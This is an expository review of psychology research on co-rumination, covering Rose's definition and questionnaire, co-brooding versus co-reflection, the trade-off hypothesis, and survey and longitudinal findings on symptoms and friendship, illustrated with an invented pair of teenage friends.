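# Co-rumination between friends and between people and AI assistants

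## What co-rumination is and how it is measured

Co-rumination is excessive, repetitive discussion of problems between two people, in which they speculate about causes and consequences and dwell on negative feelings. The developmental psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term in 2002 to describe a pattern in young people's friendships, and most research since then has studied adolescents. Friends who co-ruminate tend to be close, but they also tend to report more internalizing symptoms, meaning symptoms of depression and anxiety. Psychologists still dispute whether co-rumination causes these symptoms. The same question now applies to conversations with AI assistants, which may continue discussing a problem for longer than a friend would.

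### One problem, three conversations

Suppose a teenager called Nora has a friend, Kate, who stopped answering her messages nine days ago. Nora tells another friend, Beth.

On the walk home Nora mentions that Kate has gone quiet and that it stings. Beth says it would sting her too, and that she's glad Nora told her. Within a couple of minutes they are arguing about what to watch that evening.

Or Beth asks whether Kate has read the messages. Nora checks her phone, and Kate has. They scroll back to find where Kate's replies got shorter. Beth thinks it was the joke about Kate's brother. Nora thinks it was the party, which would mean Kate has probably told the others and the summer trip is off. Nora says she feels sick. Beth says she would too, because the same thing happened to her last year and it was the worst month of her life. Then she asks to hear Kate's last message again. They talk until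 dinner, talk again by phone at ten, and spend the next lunch break on the same messages, though Kate has sent nothing new.

Or Beth asks what Nora wants to happen. Nora wants to know whether Kate is angry with her. They agree that another text won't settle it and that Nora will talk to Kate after practice on Thursday. They spend most of an hour working out what she'll say, and then leave the subject until then.

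The co-ruminating version differs in that one friend's guess about Kate prompts the other to guess again, neither checks any of the guesses, and the next day they start over with no new facts. Nora discloses the same private hurt in every version, and Beth is always kind. Length doesn't distinguish the conversations very well either, since planning for Thursday also took a while.

### Rose's definition

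The term comes from Rose's *Co–Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* (2002), a questionnaire study of 608 pupils from third to ninth grade. *Co-Brooding and Co-Reflection as Differential Predictors of Depressive Symptoms and Friendship Quality* (Bastin, Vanhalst and colleagues, 2017) quotes her definition, "excessively discussing personal problems within a dyadic relationship" (one between two people), and lists five characteristics. Nora and Beth show all five. They talk about the problem a great deal (on the walk, on the phone and at lunch). They encourage each other to go on, as Beth does when she asks to hear the last message again. They also rehash the same material, speculate about the joke, the party and the trip, and dwell on negative feelings, Beth's as well as Nora's.

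Rose arrived at the concept of co-rumination through a puzzle about girls' friendships. WTOP's *‘Co-rumination’ and Its Relationship to Depression* (2017) recounts that when she was a graduate student at the University of Illinois, researchers saw girls' greater openness with their friends as simply an advantage, because it made the friendships closer. Observational studies and memories of her own friendships suggested to her that the effects were more mixed. *A Closer Look at Co-Rumination* also points out that by late adolescence girls are two to three times more likely than boys to experience depression, even though their closer friendships should protect them.

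Friendship researchers had found that self-disclosure brings people closer. Self-disclosure means telling another person something private, however briefly and whether or not it is a problem. Separately, researchers on coping had found that rumination makes emotional difficulties worse. Rumination is one person's repetitive, passive thinking about distress and its causes and consequences. Rose described co-rumination as the overlap of the two and predicted that it would both bring friends closer and make their emotional difficulties worse.

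Co-rumination still differs from both self-disclosure and rumination. Preddy (2010) notes in *Why does this always happen to us?*, a master's thesis on college friends, that self-disclosure can take only a sentence and can concern career goals or political views. Rumination happens inside one person's head and centres on that person's own low mood, whereas two friends can co-ruminate about a problem that belongs to one or both of them. Beth, for example, has no trouble with Kate but still takes part in the co-rumination.

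The statistics fit this placement reasonably well. In Rose's data, co-rumination scores correlated at .46 with rumination and .61 with self-disclosure, figures that *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas in the Relation between Co-Rumination* cites in support of the measure. Squaring these correlations shows that co-rumination scores share about 21% of their variation between respondents with rumination and 37% with self-disclosure. Much of the variation is not shared, though some of that will be noise. Calmes and Roberts (2008), in *Rumination in Interpersonal Relationships*, also found co-rumination statistically distinct from depressive rumination among college students. They used factor analysis, which checks whether a set of answers reflects one underlying trait or several.

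### The questionnaire

Nearly all the survey evidence comes from Rose's Co-Rumination Questionnaire. Respondents think of their closest friend of the same gender and rate 27 statements from 1 ("not at all true") to 5 ("really true"), and their score is the average rating. One statement, quoted in *Problem Talk in Adolescence* (Bastin, Mezulis and colleagues, 2021), is that when the friends discuss a problem "we try to figure out every one of the bad things that might happen". Another, quoted in *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*, is "we'll talk about every part of the problem over and over". A third is that the friends spend their time on the problem "no matter what else we could do instead".

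The 27 statements cover nine content areas. They are how often the friends discuss problems, whether they do so in place of other activities, whether the friend encourages the talk, whether the respondent does, whether they return to the same problem, whether they speculate about its causes, about its consequences and about the parts they don't understand, and whether they focus on negative feelings. Many studies use a short form with one statement per area. (Some short versions run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, so raw scores from different studies don't always compare.)

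Only one of those nine areas is about negative feelings. On the nine-item form, someone who answered 1 to the feelings item and 5 to everything else would average 41/9, or about 4.6 out of 5. Two friends who endlessly and cheerfully dissect other people's motives could therefore be scored as severe co-ruminators. Probably few real pairs answer this way, since answers to the items tend to correlate, but a high score still mainly reflects a lot of circular problem talk and only in small part shared misery.

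A self-report about "your closest friend" also scores only one of the two people involved and doesn't identify the other. Malamut and Andrews (2026), in *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks*, addressed this by giving 579 Finnish pupils a class list and asking them to mark everyone with whom they discussed problems or feelings. More than half marked at least two classmates. Where both pupils took part in the study, 37% of nominations were unreturned, meaning that one pupil marked the other but wasn't marked back. Pupils then rated how much they co-ruminated with each person they had marked, and the average of those ratings correlated at .62 with the traditional questionnaire. The questionnaire therefore captures a good part of what happens across several friendships, but also misses a good part. The class list can't include a best friend in another class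 or school.

A person's closest friend can also change. In the 2017 study of Belgian pupils, 127 of the 455 who answered again after two months named a different best friend. A change in someone's score over time may therefore reflect a change of friend rather than a change of habit, so the study kept only the pupils whose best friend had stayed the same.

The two people in a relationship may also disagree about how much they co-ruminate. *Decomposing variance in co-rumination using dyadic daily diary* reports that members of couples agreed so little on this that the researchers could not reliably measure change in the couple as a unit. The study was of couples, not school friends, but there is no obvious reason why fourteen-year-olds would agree more. Malamut and Andrews also worry that adolescents who are already depressed or anxious may report more co-rumination than actually takes place,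 which would by itself produce a link between reported co-rumination and symptoms.

### Where co-rumination shades into other kinds of talk

Venting is closely related to co-rumination. Psyche's *Rehashing your problems with friends can turn into a bad habit* quotes Rose on the belief, at least in Western cultures, that "getting problems off our chest" makes people feel better. Someone who vents is releasing a feeling and needs little from the listener beyond patience. In a borderline case, Nora complains about Kate for forty minutes, repeating herself, while Beth does the dishes and says "mm". Nora is rehashing the problem and dwelling on it, but the two aren't encouraging each other, so by Rose's description this is still venting. It would stop being venting if Beth began asking what exactly Kate had said. The questionnaire might not distinguish the two cases, because most of its statements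 begin with "we" and Nora would be answering for both friends.

Validation is harder to distinguish from co-rumination, because co-ruminating friends do a lot of it. A validating reply treats the speaker's feelings as understandable, but it need not endorse her reading of events. "Of course you're hurt" only validates, while "Of course you're hurt, what a cruel thing to do to you" also assumes that Kate is hurting Nora on purpose, and an assumption like that can lead to another hour of speculation. Researchers don't always code validation and agreement separately. Preddy's scheme for transcripts of friends' conversations has a single category for replies that support the speaker and replies that agree with her, such as "I think you're right", and the frequency of those replies correlated at .51 with co-rumination. The scheme classes "Try to think about it from his perspective" as non-support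 and disagreement. Many therapists would call that reframing, which means helping the speaker see the event in another way, and would count it as help.

In excessive reassurance seeking, a person keeps asking for the same assurance, usually about whether others like or value them, after already receiving it. If Nora asks Beth for the sixth time that week whether Kate hates her, the exchange resembles co-rumination in being repetitive, unhappy and between two people. But Nora wants a short answer, and she would drop the subject if she could believe Beth's "no". If Beth instead replies "why, what would she hate you for?" and they start going through possible reasons, the request for reassurance has started a co-ruminating conversation. I suspect that reassurance seeking often turns into co-rumination this way.

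Ordinary support is the hardest thing to distinguish from co-rumination, because it contains some of every ingredient. In Quartz's *If you're going to vent about your problems, do it right*, Bastin said the harm arises when friends have such discussions "all the time and forget to create a balance". But if Nora's father is in intensive care and Beth spends every evening for two weeks going over the same fears with her, they would score high on almost every item, and it is hard to say what better balance they should have struck. Malamut and Andrews offer some support for distinguishing problem talk from co-rumination. Pupils with more problem-talk partners had slightly fewer internalizing symptoms, while pupils who co-ruminated more with those partners had more.

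### Co-brooding and co-reflection

In 2014, Bastin and co-workers divided co-rumination into co-brooding and co-reflection. They adapted the distinction from research on solitary rumination, where brooding is fairly consistently associated with depression and reflection seems harmless or even useful. Co-brooding is the passive component, in which two people catastrophize and linger on negative feelings together. Co-reflection is more active, and involves trying together to understand a problem and its causes. Nora and Beth are co-reflecting when they work out that Kate's replies got shorter after the party, but they are co-brooding by the time they imagine the summer trip being cancelled.

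The co-brooding and co-reflection scores each use six statements from Rose's questionnaire. For example, a statement about figuring out all the bad things that might happen counts towards co-brooding, and one about discussing all the reasons why the problem might have happened counts towards co-reflection. In the 2017 data, a two-component model fitted the answers significantly better than a one-component model, but both fitted well (.97 and .95 on a common fit index with a maximum of 1). Adolescents who co-brood evidently tend to co-reflect too. The case for separating the two therefore depends more on whether the scores predict different later outcomes than on how the answers cluster. The first studies suggested that co-brooding precedes rises in depressive symptoms and co-reflection precedes falls.

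Other researchers define co-rumination differently. *Development and Initial Validation of the Positive and Negative Co-Rumination Scale* (2023) counts affirmation, problem solving and enhancing the friendship as "positive co-rumination". The hour spent planning for Thursday would qualify on that scale, although Calmes and Roberts describe co-rumination as talk that focuses relatively little on solutions. Comparing studies therefore requires checking what each one measured.

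### The trade-off hypothesis

Rose predicted that co-rumination would have the effects of both self-disclosure and rumination, improving the friendship while worsening the friends' emotional health. This prediction is now known as the trade-off hypothesis. Her 2002 survey found both associations, but either claim could be true without the other.

The friendship claim is that co-ruminating makes two people closer or makes them value the friendship more. It would be false if being close merely gave people someone to co-ruminate with. The symptom claim is that co-ruminating makes one or both of them more depressed or anxious. It would be false if unhappy people simply had more problems to discuss. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, so a study that measures only symptoms cannot show a trade-off between better friendships and worse symptoms.

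Both claims could hold on average without holding for the same people. Malamut and Andrews cite recent studies in which some adolescents only benefit from co-rumination, some are only harmed by it, and some experience both. *The association of Big-Five personality with co-rumination and its trade-off effect* likewise describes a high-risk group more prone to develop symptoms than to gain a better friendship. "Trade-off" is the wrong word for people who experience only the benefit or only the harm.

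### A broader theory

*Reconceptualizing co-rumination* (2026), a theoretical paper in press at *Psychological Review*, argues that the field has spent long enough on the trade-off hypothesis. It describes co-rumination as a social way of regulating emotion that involves "extensive and exhaustive" discussion of stressors, problems and negative emotions. It calls for attention to both partners, what they discuss, the goals of the conversation and who the partner is. An earlier preprint said more bluntly that the narrow focus on the trade-off, mostly in adolescents, had "precluded important advancements".

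Studying both partners means asking what Beth contributes to the conversation and how it affects her. *It takes two to co-ruminate* (2025) argues that researchers usually study the person seeking support or give the pair one joint rating, which makes it hard to separate each person's part. If Beth suggests most of the worst-case outcomes, that matters to anyone hoping to change the conversation.

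Rose's definition refers to personal problems, but people also co-ruminate about issues that affect everyone. *Beyond the Trade-Off* (DiGiovanni, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, tracked people's co-rumination about social and political issues around the 2024 US presidential election. People took more political action on days and in weeks when they co-ruminated more than was usual for them. This result fits poorly with the view of co-rumination as passive talk that displaces action.

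People's goals could distinguish conversations that look identical in a transcript. Nora may want to understand Kate, to feel that Beth is on her side, or to put off a phone call she dreads, and a conversation may fail at one of these and succeed at another. The partner can also differ. In *Transgression-Related Co-Rumination*, Thai, Wenzel and Okimoto study talk in which a victim and an offender come to terms with the wrong. Nora might cover the same ground about the nine days with Kate as she did with Beth, but Kate knows the answer.

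The psychologist Brett Peters, presenting the same reconceptualization with findings from seven studies and 1,511 people, adds that what counts as a harm or a benefit depends on the social context. That seems right, since anger about an election may spoil someone's evening but also lead them to volunteer. However, the more kinds of conversation the word covers, the less a finding about one kind, such as conversations between adolescent best friends, reveals about the others.

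### Does "excessive" assume the harm?

The new definition uses "extensive" where Rose's uses "excessively", although Rose also wrote "extensively" in the abstract of the 2002 paper. The difference matters because if "excessive" means "more than is good for them", then co-rumination is harmful by definition, the symptom claim is true without any data, and a pair who talked for hours and felt fine were not co-ruminating. Obraztsova (2015) comes close to this meaning in *Exploring Co-Rumination as an Interpersonal Vulnerability to Depression*, which defines co-rumination as problem talk "at the expense of" other and potentially more productive activities. Vuijk and Norrgren (2026) seem to assume the opposite in *Prevention of excessive co-rumination in adolescent girls*, since the word "excessive" in the title would be redundant if all co-rumination were excessive.

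The questionnaire mostly avoids making co-rumination harmful by definition. It sets no threshold above which talk becomes excessive, and no item asks whether the talk helped. It measures how much people co-ruminate, so research could have found either that people with higher scores have more symptoms or that they don't. However, the content area about discussing problems instead of doing other things counts a possible harm as part of the behaviour. The score also doesn't account for the size of the problem. Nora can get the same score whether she is talking about her father in intensive care or about nine days of unanswered messages, though she is obviously talking too much only in the second case.

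## Surveys: who co-ruminates and how they feel

Rose's 2002 survey covered 608 pupils in third, fifth, seventh and ninth grade (roughly ages eight to fifteen). Those who co-ruminated more reported closer and better friendships, but also more internalizing symptoms. Girls co-ruminated more than boys. According to Calmes and Roberts, the gap widened with age because girls' scores rose from grade to grade and boys' didn't. Girls' and boys' rates of depression diverge at about the same age.

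Rose also found that the overlap between co-rumination and solitary rumination accounted for the link with symptoms, while the overlap with self-disclosure accounted for the link with friendship. This fits the idea that co-rumination is a mixture of rumination and self-disclosure, but the link with symptoms still has two possible explanations. An evening with Beth may leave Nora still turning Kate's messages over in bed, and this solitary brooding may lower her mood. Or Nora may brood anyway, feel miserable because of it, and talk to Beth about whatever is on her mind. Beth's questions do harm only in the first case, but a survey could produce the same figures in both.

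In Rose's data, co-rumination partly explained why girls had more symptoms and closer friendships than boys. Calmes and Roberts reported a much larger share among 345 students at the University at Buffalo, attributing almost 98% of the sex difference in depression to co-rumination. That figure is hard to accept because it comes from adding the two steps of the indirect effect, from sex to co-rumination and from co-rumination to depression, when they should be multiplied. Multiplying the rounded coefficients (.03 and .10) gives .003, the same size as the part of the sex difference that doesn't run through co-rumination, so the share is probably nearer half. Calmes and Roberts found no significant indirect effect for anxiety.

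### How strong the link with symptoms is

Two meta-analyses have pooled the surveys. The first combined 38 studies of 12,829 children, adolescents and young adults from the general community. Its average correlations between co-rumination and four measures of depression, anxiety and internalizing problems ranged from .14 to .26. The second, *The Relationship Between Co-rumination and Depressive Symptoms* (Dong, Qi and Zhao, 2025), combined 66 studies of 27,794 people and found a correlation of .128 between the two (95% confidence interval .106 to .150).

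An interval that narrow leaves little doubt that the association exists, but it is small. A correlation of .128 means that the two measures share about 1.6% of their variation, and even the highest figure in the earlier analysis, .26, means just under 7%. Suppose we split a large group at the median on both measures. If the correlation is .128 and scores follow the usual bell curve, about 54 of every 100 people in the more co-ruminating half will also be in the more depressed half, compared with 50 by chance. At .26 it would be 58. We could therefore infer very little about whether Nora is depressed from how she talks to Beth. We could infer more from how much she ruminates alone, since solitary rumination correlated at .55 with depression in the Buffalo sample, against .23 for co-rumination with the closest friend.

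The meta-analyses differ on age. The earlier one found no effect, while Dong and colleagues found a weaker link in adolescents than in undergraduates and adults, even though researchers have worried about co-rumination mostly in adolescents. Neither analysis found that the link depended on sex. Both found signs that its strength depends on the questionnaire used. In the 2025 analysis, Rose's original version gave stronger correlations than the alternatives, though the difference was only marginally significant.

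Badawi and Ingram (2025) are more worried in *Co-rumination and depression*, a systematic review from the same month. They think co-rumination "may deserve a prominent place" among the many variables associated with risk for depression, but ask for more research to replicate the findings. They name three routes from co-rumination to depression. In stress generation, people's own behaviour brings on new stressful events, as it would if an evening of speculation led Nora to send Kate an accusing text. In depression contagion, one friend's symptoms spread to the other. The third route is through conversations between parents and children. A shared 1.6% doesn't justify a prominent place by itself, so the case has to rest on these processes, which take time and can't be observed with a single round of questionnaires.

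### Two effects that may cancel out

A small average correlation can also result from two larger effects in opposite directions. Dong and colleagues propose something like this, with a "positive path" from co-rumination to adaptive responses and a "negative path" to distress.

*The association of Big-Five personality with co-rumination and its trade-off effect* reports a survey of 765 pupils aged 12 to 20 at four schools in Nanning, in southern China. Most earlier samples were Western, but the basic results look similar. Co-rumination correlated at .12 with depression, .19 with anxiety and .43 with friendship quality.

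In the Nanning data, pupils who co-ruminated more also brooded more, and those who brooded more were more depressed. Multiplying these two associations gives an indirect effect of about +.15. But pupils who co-ruminated more also had better friendships, and those with better friendships were less depressed, which gives an indirect effect of about −.16. The two effects nearly cancelled, and the model still showed a direct link of .13 between co-rumination and depression that neither explained. For anxiety, the indirect effect through brooding was somewhat larger than the one through friendship (.11 against −.07).

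Neuroticism, a personality trait marked by a lasting tendency towards worry and low mood, correlated at .21 with co-rumination and at .60 with depression. Controlling for it with the standard partial-correlation formula reduces the correlation between co-rumination and depression from .12 to about zero, and the correlation with anxiety from .19 to about .10. When the researchers controlled for all five personality traits together, the direct links and the helpful route through friendship both lost significance. The route through brooding remained significant, so the researchers infer that the risks of co-rumination may outweigh its benefits.

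That inference seems too quick. Their model controlled for personality at the other steps but not at the step from co-rumination to brooding, even though neuroticism and brooding correlated at .54. However, controlling for neuroticism may remove too much, because questions about neuroticism and depression cover similar feelings. The safest reading is that some of the link between co-rumination and symptoms reflects the kind of person who co-ruminates, and that these data can't be used to determine how much.

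### The link with friendship is larger, and partly built in

Co-rumination correlates much more strongly with good friendships than with symptoms. In the Buffalo survey, co-rumination with the closest friend correlated at .53 with satisfaction with that friendship, which means the two shared 28% of their variation. The corresponding figure in Nanning was 19%.

However, part of the association comes from the wording of the questions. The six items Calmes and Roberts used to measure satisfaction included how far students could turn to the friend "for advice about problems" and count on the friend to listen when they were angry with someone else. Friends who discuss problems all the time will score high on both questionnaires almost by definition. The Nanning researchers dropped one friendship item because it overlapped with co-rumination, but kept a set of items on intimate exchange.

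The class-list survey by Malamut and Andrews mostly avoids this difficulty. For the friendship questions, pupils rated only how satisfied they were with each friend, how satisfied they thought the friend was, and how close they felt. The association between these ratings and co-rumination falls to .20. Wording doesn't explain the whole drop, because this survey averaged over several friends in a class, while the others asked about one best friend.

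### Having people to talk to, and how one talks with them

Malamut and Andrews could also separate how many friends a pupil talks to about a problem from how much the pupil talks with each one, which the usual questionnaire combines. Nora might tell three friends about Kate and spend ten minutes with each, or tell only Beth and spend the week talking about it. The 579 Finnish pupils averaged 14 years old and came from 77 classes in six schools. About 22% marked nobody on the class list, and the average pupil marked two classmates. The co-rumination scores come from four statements about each marked classmate.

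The coefficients below are standardized. Each is the difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in the predictor.

| Predictor | Friendship satisfaction and closeness | Internalizing symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classmates with whom the pupil discusses problems | .19 | −.12 |
| Average co-rumination with those classmates | .20 | .22 |

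Having more confidants and co-ruminating more were both associated with better friendships, but they had opposite associations with symptoms. Each extra confidant was associated with a symptom score 0.05 points lower (95% interval .02 to .08), and each extra point on the five-point co-rumination scale with a score 0.16 points higher (.09 to .23). On average, a pupil who scored 4 on co-rumination would have a symptom score almost half a standard deviation higher than a pupil who scored 2. That difference is noticeable, but co-rumination accounted for only about 5% of the variation in symptoms across the sample.

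The co-rumination results remained when the researchers controlled for age and gender, and they were similar when pupils answered again two to four weeks later. The association between having more confidants and having fewer symptoms was less consistent. It remained when the researchers controlled for the number of friends, so it doesn't simply reflect popularity, but in the second round it was significant only after they controlled for age and gender.

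Malamut and Andrews suggest that talking about problems may itself protect adolescents, and that the risk lies in how they do it. The numbers fit that view, but they also fit the explanation that depressed pupils withdraw from their classmates and so have fewer people to mark on the list. The co-rumination row leaves out pupils who marked nobody, since they had no one to rate, and those pupils may most need a friend to talk to.

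Pupils in the survey discussed problems with only about 40% of the classmates they called friends. They reported more co-rumination when the other pupil had marked them in return (3.61 on the five-point scale, against 3.09), which makes sense for a habit that depends on mutual encouragement. Pupils with more confidants co-ruminated slightly less with each of them (a correlation of −.13).

### Girls, boys and the person they talk to

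In the first meta-analysis, girls and women scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on co-rumination than boys and men, which puts the average girl above about 71% of boys. The gap varies widely between samples. *A Closer Look at Co-Rumination* contrasts a gap of 1.27 standard deviations among seventh and ninth graders, from a later study by Rose's group, with 0.69 among the Buffalo students. In Nanning the gap was only about 0.16, and girls' higher neuroticism explained some of it.

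Most of these figures come from questions about a closest friend of the same sex. They compare girls talking to girls with boys talking to boys, so they don't measure how much girls and boys co-ruminate overall. Calmes and Roberts also asked their students about other people. On a scale from 16 to 80, women averaged 54.8 with their closest female friend and men 45.1 with their closest male friend. With a romantic partner the gap disappeared, with women averaging 52.7 and men 53.5. Men evidently can co-ruminate, and these men did it more with a partner than with a male friend.

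When students reported on roommates of their own sex, the difference between women and men was also small and not significant (37.5 for women and 34.9 for men). This is evidence against the idea that the listener's sex explains everything, with men opening up once the listener is a woman. Something about close friendships seems to separate the sexes, but the survey doesn't show what it is.

The link with symptoms also depended on the listener. Co-rumination with the closest friend correlated at .23 with depression and .21 with anxiety, but co-rumination with a romantic partner or roommate correlated at .05 or less with both. If going over problems lowers people's mood whoever the listener is, the partner and roommate correlations should have been higher. However, only 251 students reported on a partner and 222 on a roommate, and a correlation as small as the pooled .128 can easily go undetected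 in samples of that size.

Parents fall somewhere in between. Of the students who described talking with the parent they felt closest to, 84% described their mother. Co-rumination with a parent correlated with relationship satisfaction (.41) and slightly with anxiety (.15), but not with depression (.01). Sons and daughters co-ruminated with their mothers about equally. The talk was less mutual than between friends. The correlation between discussing one's own problems and discussing the other person's was .66 with parents, compared with .87 with friends. These results only modestly support the parent-child route that Badawi and Ingram describe.

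A separate question is whether co-rumination goes with symptoms more strongly in women. *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas*, a survey of young adults, found a significant association with depression among women and none among men. But two meta-analyses found no such difference, and neither did Malamut and Andrews. On current evidence the sexes differ in how much they co-ruminate with friends, and probably not much in how they feel at a given level of it. (Studies that follow adolescents over months have produced their own disagreement about sex differences in later symptoms.)

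### What answers given on one day cannot settle

Most obviously, unhappy people have more to talk about. If Kate's silence makes Nora miserable and also gives her and Beth something to discuss all week, Nora's scores on both questionnaires will rise even if the talking has no effect on her mood. Calmes and Roberts tried to test the direction of cause by reversing their model, so that depression led to co-rumination, and found no significant indirect effect. That isn't strong evidence, because all the answers came from one session, and comparing how well two models fit the same correlations can't show which came first.

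The questionnaires also measure distress, although they are meant to measure talk. One of the Finnish statements is about spending a long time discussing how upset the two friends are. Pupils who are seldom upset, and whose friends are seldom upset either, can hardly agree with that, however much they all talk. This might be one reason Rose's original questionnaire correlates more strongly with depression than other measures do. Another might be that it is longer than most of the alternatives, since longer questionnaires tend to be more reliable.

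The same person usually fills in all the questionnaires. Malamut and Andrews worry that depressed or anxious pupils may over-report co-rumination, and someone who tends to choose high ratings will do so throughout. *A Closer Look at Co-Rumination* also collected teachers' reports on its 146 high-school students. Co-rumination was associated with anxiety, depression and aggressive behaviour as the students reported them, but not as their teachers did. The result for aggressive behaviour suggests that a general habit of reporting trouble may be part of the explanation. Teachers' reports are imperfect too, since a student can be very low without a teacher noticing.

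Teachers can more easily see who gets on with whom, and they did rate students who co-ruminated more as less accepted by their peers. Those students also reported having fewer friends. Long talks about problems may wear out everyone except the closest friend, or students with few friends may rely more on the ones they have.

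## Studies that follow young people over months

A survey taken on one day can't show whether Nora was already low before she and Beth began spending their evenings on Kate. Researchers who question the same pupils again some months later can test whether earlier co-rumination predicts later symptoms. They usually include each pupil's earlier symptoms in the prediction too, to account for how low she already was. When they write that co-rumination "predicted increases" in depression, they mean that pupils who co-ruminated more in September had more symptoms in March than pupils who felt equally low in September but co-ruminated less. This can be true even if nobody's symptoms rose, because those who co-ruminated more may have improved less than the others.

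### A loop in girls' friendships

For *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination with Friendship and Emotional Adjustment*, Rose, Carlson and Waller (2007) questioned young people from middle childhood to mid-adolescence twice, six months apart. Among girls, those who co-ruminated more at the start went on to have more symptoms of depression and anxiety, but also better friendships. Girls who started with more symptoms or better friendships also went on to co-ruminate more.

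Boys with more symptoms or better friendships also went on to co-ruminate more. Co-rumination predicted better friendships for boys too, but not more symptoms. On these results, only girls face a trade-off between better friendships and emotional health.

That difference between the sexes has not replicated well. Bastin and colleagues list four later studies in which the link between co-rumination and depression was no stronger in girls than in boys.

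The loop would mean that both explanations of the survey results are partly right, since unhappy girls talk more about problems and the talk is followed by more unhappiness. It would also make the risk harder for adults to notice, because the girl appears to have a supportive friend. But most girls who co-ruminate don't become steadily more depressed year after year, so either the links are weak or something regularly interrupts the loop.

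### How large the links might be

Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017) report enough correlations in *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* to give a rough idea of the size of each link. They questioned 526 adolescents three times, eight months apart. The adolescents were 14 on average, and most attended the same Swedish school.

Call the predictor x and the outcome y, and number the rounds 1 and 2. The standardized coefficient for x, holding the earlier level of y constant, is

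(r(x₁,y₂) − r(x₁,y₁) × r(y₁,y₂)) / (1 − r(x₁,y₁)²)

where r is a correlation. Co-rumination in the first round correlated at .08 with depressive symptoms in that round and at .09 with symptoms in the second. Symptoms in the two rounds correlated at .66. The coefficient is therefore (.09 − .08 × .66) / (1 − .08²), or about .04. The same calculation gives the other three links.

| Earlier predictor | Outcome eight months later | Correlation | Coefficient, holding the earlier outcome constant |
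|---|---|---|---|
| Co-rumination | Depressive symptoms | .09 | .04 |
| Depressive symptoms | Co-rumination | .02 | −.03 |
| Co-rumination | Friendship quality | .43 | .23 |
| Friendship quality | Co-rumination | .41 | .05 |

Only the link from co-rumination to later friendship quality is sizeable, and some of it may come from the questions, which covered whether the friend "pays attention to my feelings". A pupil one standard deviation above average in co-rumination would have later symptoms only 0.04 standard deviations higher. These figures combine girls and boys, so the link could be somewhat larger in girls. They also come from simple correlations, whereas Van Zalk and Tillfors fitted a more complex model.

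### Later symptoms and later illness

Other studies found a clearer link with symptoms. Hankin, Stone and Wright questioned 350 pupils in sixth to tenth grade four times, five weeks apart. The pupils' co-rumination at the start predicted how their internalizing symptoms changed over the next four months. The pupils also reported stressful events, and the results supported the idea of a cycle in which co-rumination, trouble with other people and symptoms increase one another.

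Such a cycle is plausible because co-rumination can lead to new conflicts. After an evening of guessing at Kate's motives, Nora may be cold to Kate at school and start a real quarrel. Another study followed 628 adolescents and found that those with more depressive symptoms later had more stress of several kinds, from arguments with peers to trouble at school. How strongly their symptoms predicted peer stress depended on how much they co-ruminated and on whether they were girls or boys.

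Most of this research measures symptoms on a scale where nearly everyone scores above zero. The evidence is stronger for clinical depression, which is a more serious outcome. Over a two-year follow-up, adolescents who had co-ruminated more at the start became clinically depressed sooner. The researchers used survival analysis, which compares how long people go before an event and can include those who never experience it. Co-rumination still predicted earlier onset when they controlled for depressive symptoms and solitary rumination at the start. It also predicted the severity and length of episodes, and helped to account for girls becoming depressed sooner than boys. Bastin and colleagues note that co-rumination also predicts first episodes, and a history of depression can't explain that link.

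In several other studies, co-rumination didn't predict later symptoms. *Clarifying co-rumination* followed 83 girls in early adolescence. Those who co-ruminated more had more depressive symptoms at the time, but co-rumination didn't predict changes in their symptoms. *Understanding Gender Differences in Internalizing Symptoms* (Capili, Bastin and Bolden, 2026) followed 437 Dutch pupils for two months and also measured empathetic distress, meaning how upset someone becomes at another person's troubles. Neither co-rumination nor empathetic distress predicted later anxiety or depression once the researchers controlled for earlier symptoms.

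These failures to find a link over time don't rule out a small one. A study of 83 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about .30 or larger. With 437 people, the threshold is about .13. If the true correlation over time is .05 or .10, most studies of these sizes should miss it and a few should find it. The literature roughly fits that pattern, but the same pattern could arise if there were no link and researchers published chance findings more readily than null results.

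### From one friend to the other

Co-rumination might also spread symptoms between friends, which psychologists call contagion. For example, if Beth is depressed in September, Nora might become depressed by March. Psychologists already had evidence that friends who talk approvingly about breaking rules encourage each other to break them, and they wondered whether talking about worries could spread depression and anxiety in a similar way.

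To test this, researchers need answers from both friends. They ask whether Beth's symptoms predict how much the pair co-ruminate, and then whether co-rumination predicts Nora's later symptoms, holding her own earlier symptoms constant. Multiplying the two coefficients gives the amount of contagion that could happen through co-rumination. With invented coefficients of .20 and .15, a one-standard-deviation difference in Beth's symptoms would lead, through co-rumination, to a difference of .03 standard deviations in Nora's. The researchers who ran this test concluded that co-rumination helps symptoms spread from friend to friend.

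Their result suggests that co-rumination may also harm the listener, whereas most research treats it as a risk to the person with the problem. Nora may become depressed by helping Beth. But a common cause is hard to rule out, because friends share teachers, exams and enemies. If Kate has dropped both Nora and Beth, they may both become unhappy and talk about it constantly without either making the other worse.

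### From talking together to brooding alone

Rose's 2002 survey left open whether co-rumination makes people brood more by themselves or whether people who already brood also do it aloud. *Preliminary evidence that co-rumination fosters adolescents’ depression risk by increasing rumination* (Stone and Gibb, 2014) tested the first possibility by questioning 201 first-year high-school students twice over six months. Students who co-ruminated more later ruminated more on their own, and rumination predicted increases in depressive symptoms. Co-rumination had no significant direct effect on the change in symptoms.

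On this account, the harm happens after the conversation, when Beth has gone home and Nora lies awake going over the explanations they came up with together. Co-rumination should come first, then a rise in rumination, and then a rise in depression. Researchers need three rounds of questions to observe this sequence, so two are not enough.

Felton, Cole and colleagues (2019), in *Talking Together, Thinking Alone*, reached a similar conclusion with 360 young people. Co-rumination helped to explain why girls ruminated more than boys, and it predicted later rumination, while rumination didn't predict later co-rumination. This is evidence against the idea that co-rumination is just rumination done with someone else. In an earlier doctoral thesis, *An Examination of the Cognitive, Personality, and Social Components*, Felton (2011) questioned 363 pupils in fifth to ninth grade twice, four months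 apart. Both co-rumination and depression predicted more rumination later. The two samples are so close in size that they may share many participants, in which case the studies shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

A longer study produced a similar result over two years. Co-rumination didn't predict depressive symptoms directly, but it had an indirect effect through brooding. Neither brooding nor depressive symptoms predicted increases in co-rumination, and the results were the same for both sexes and at different ages.

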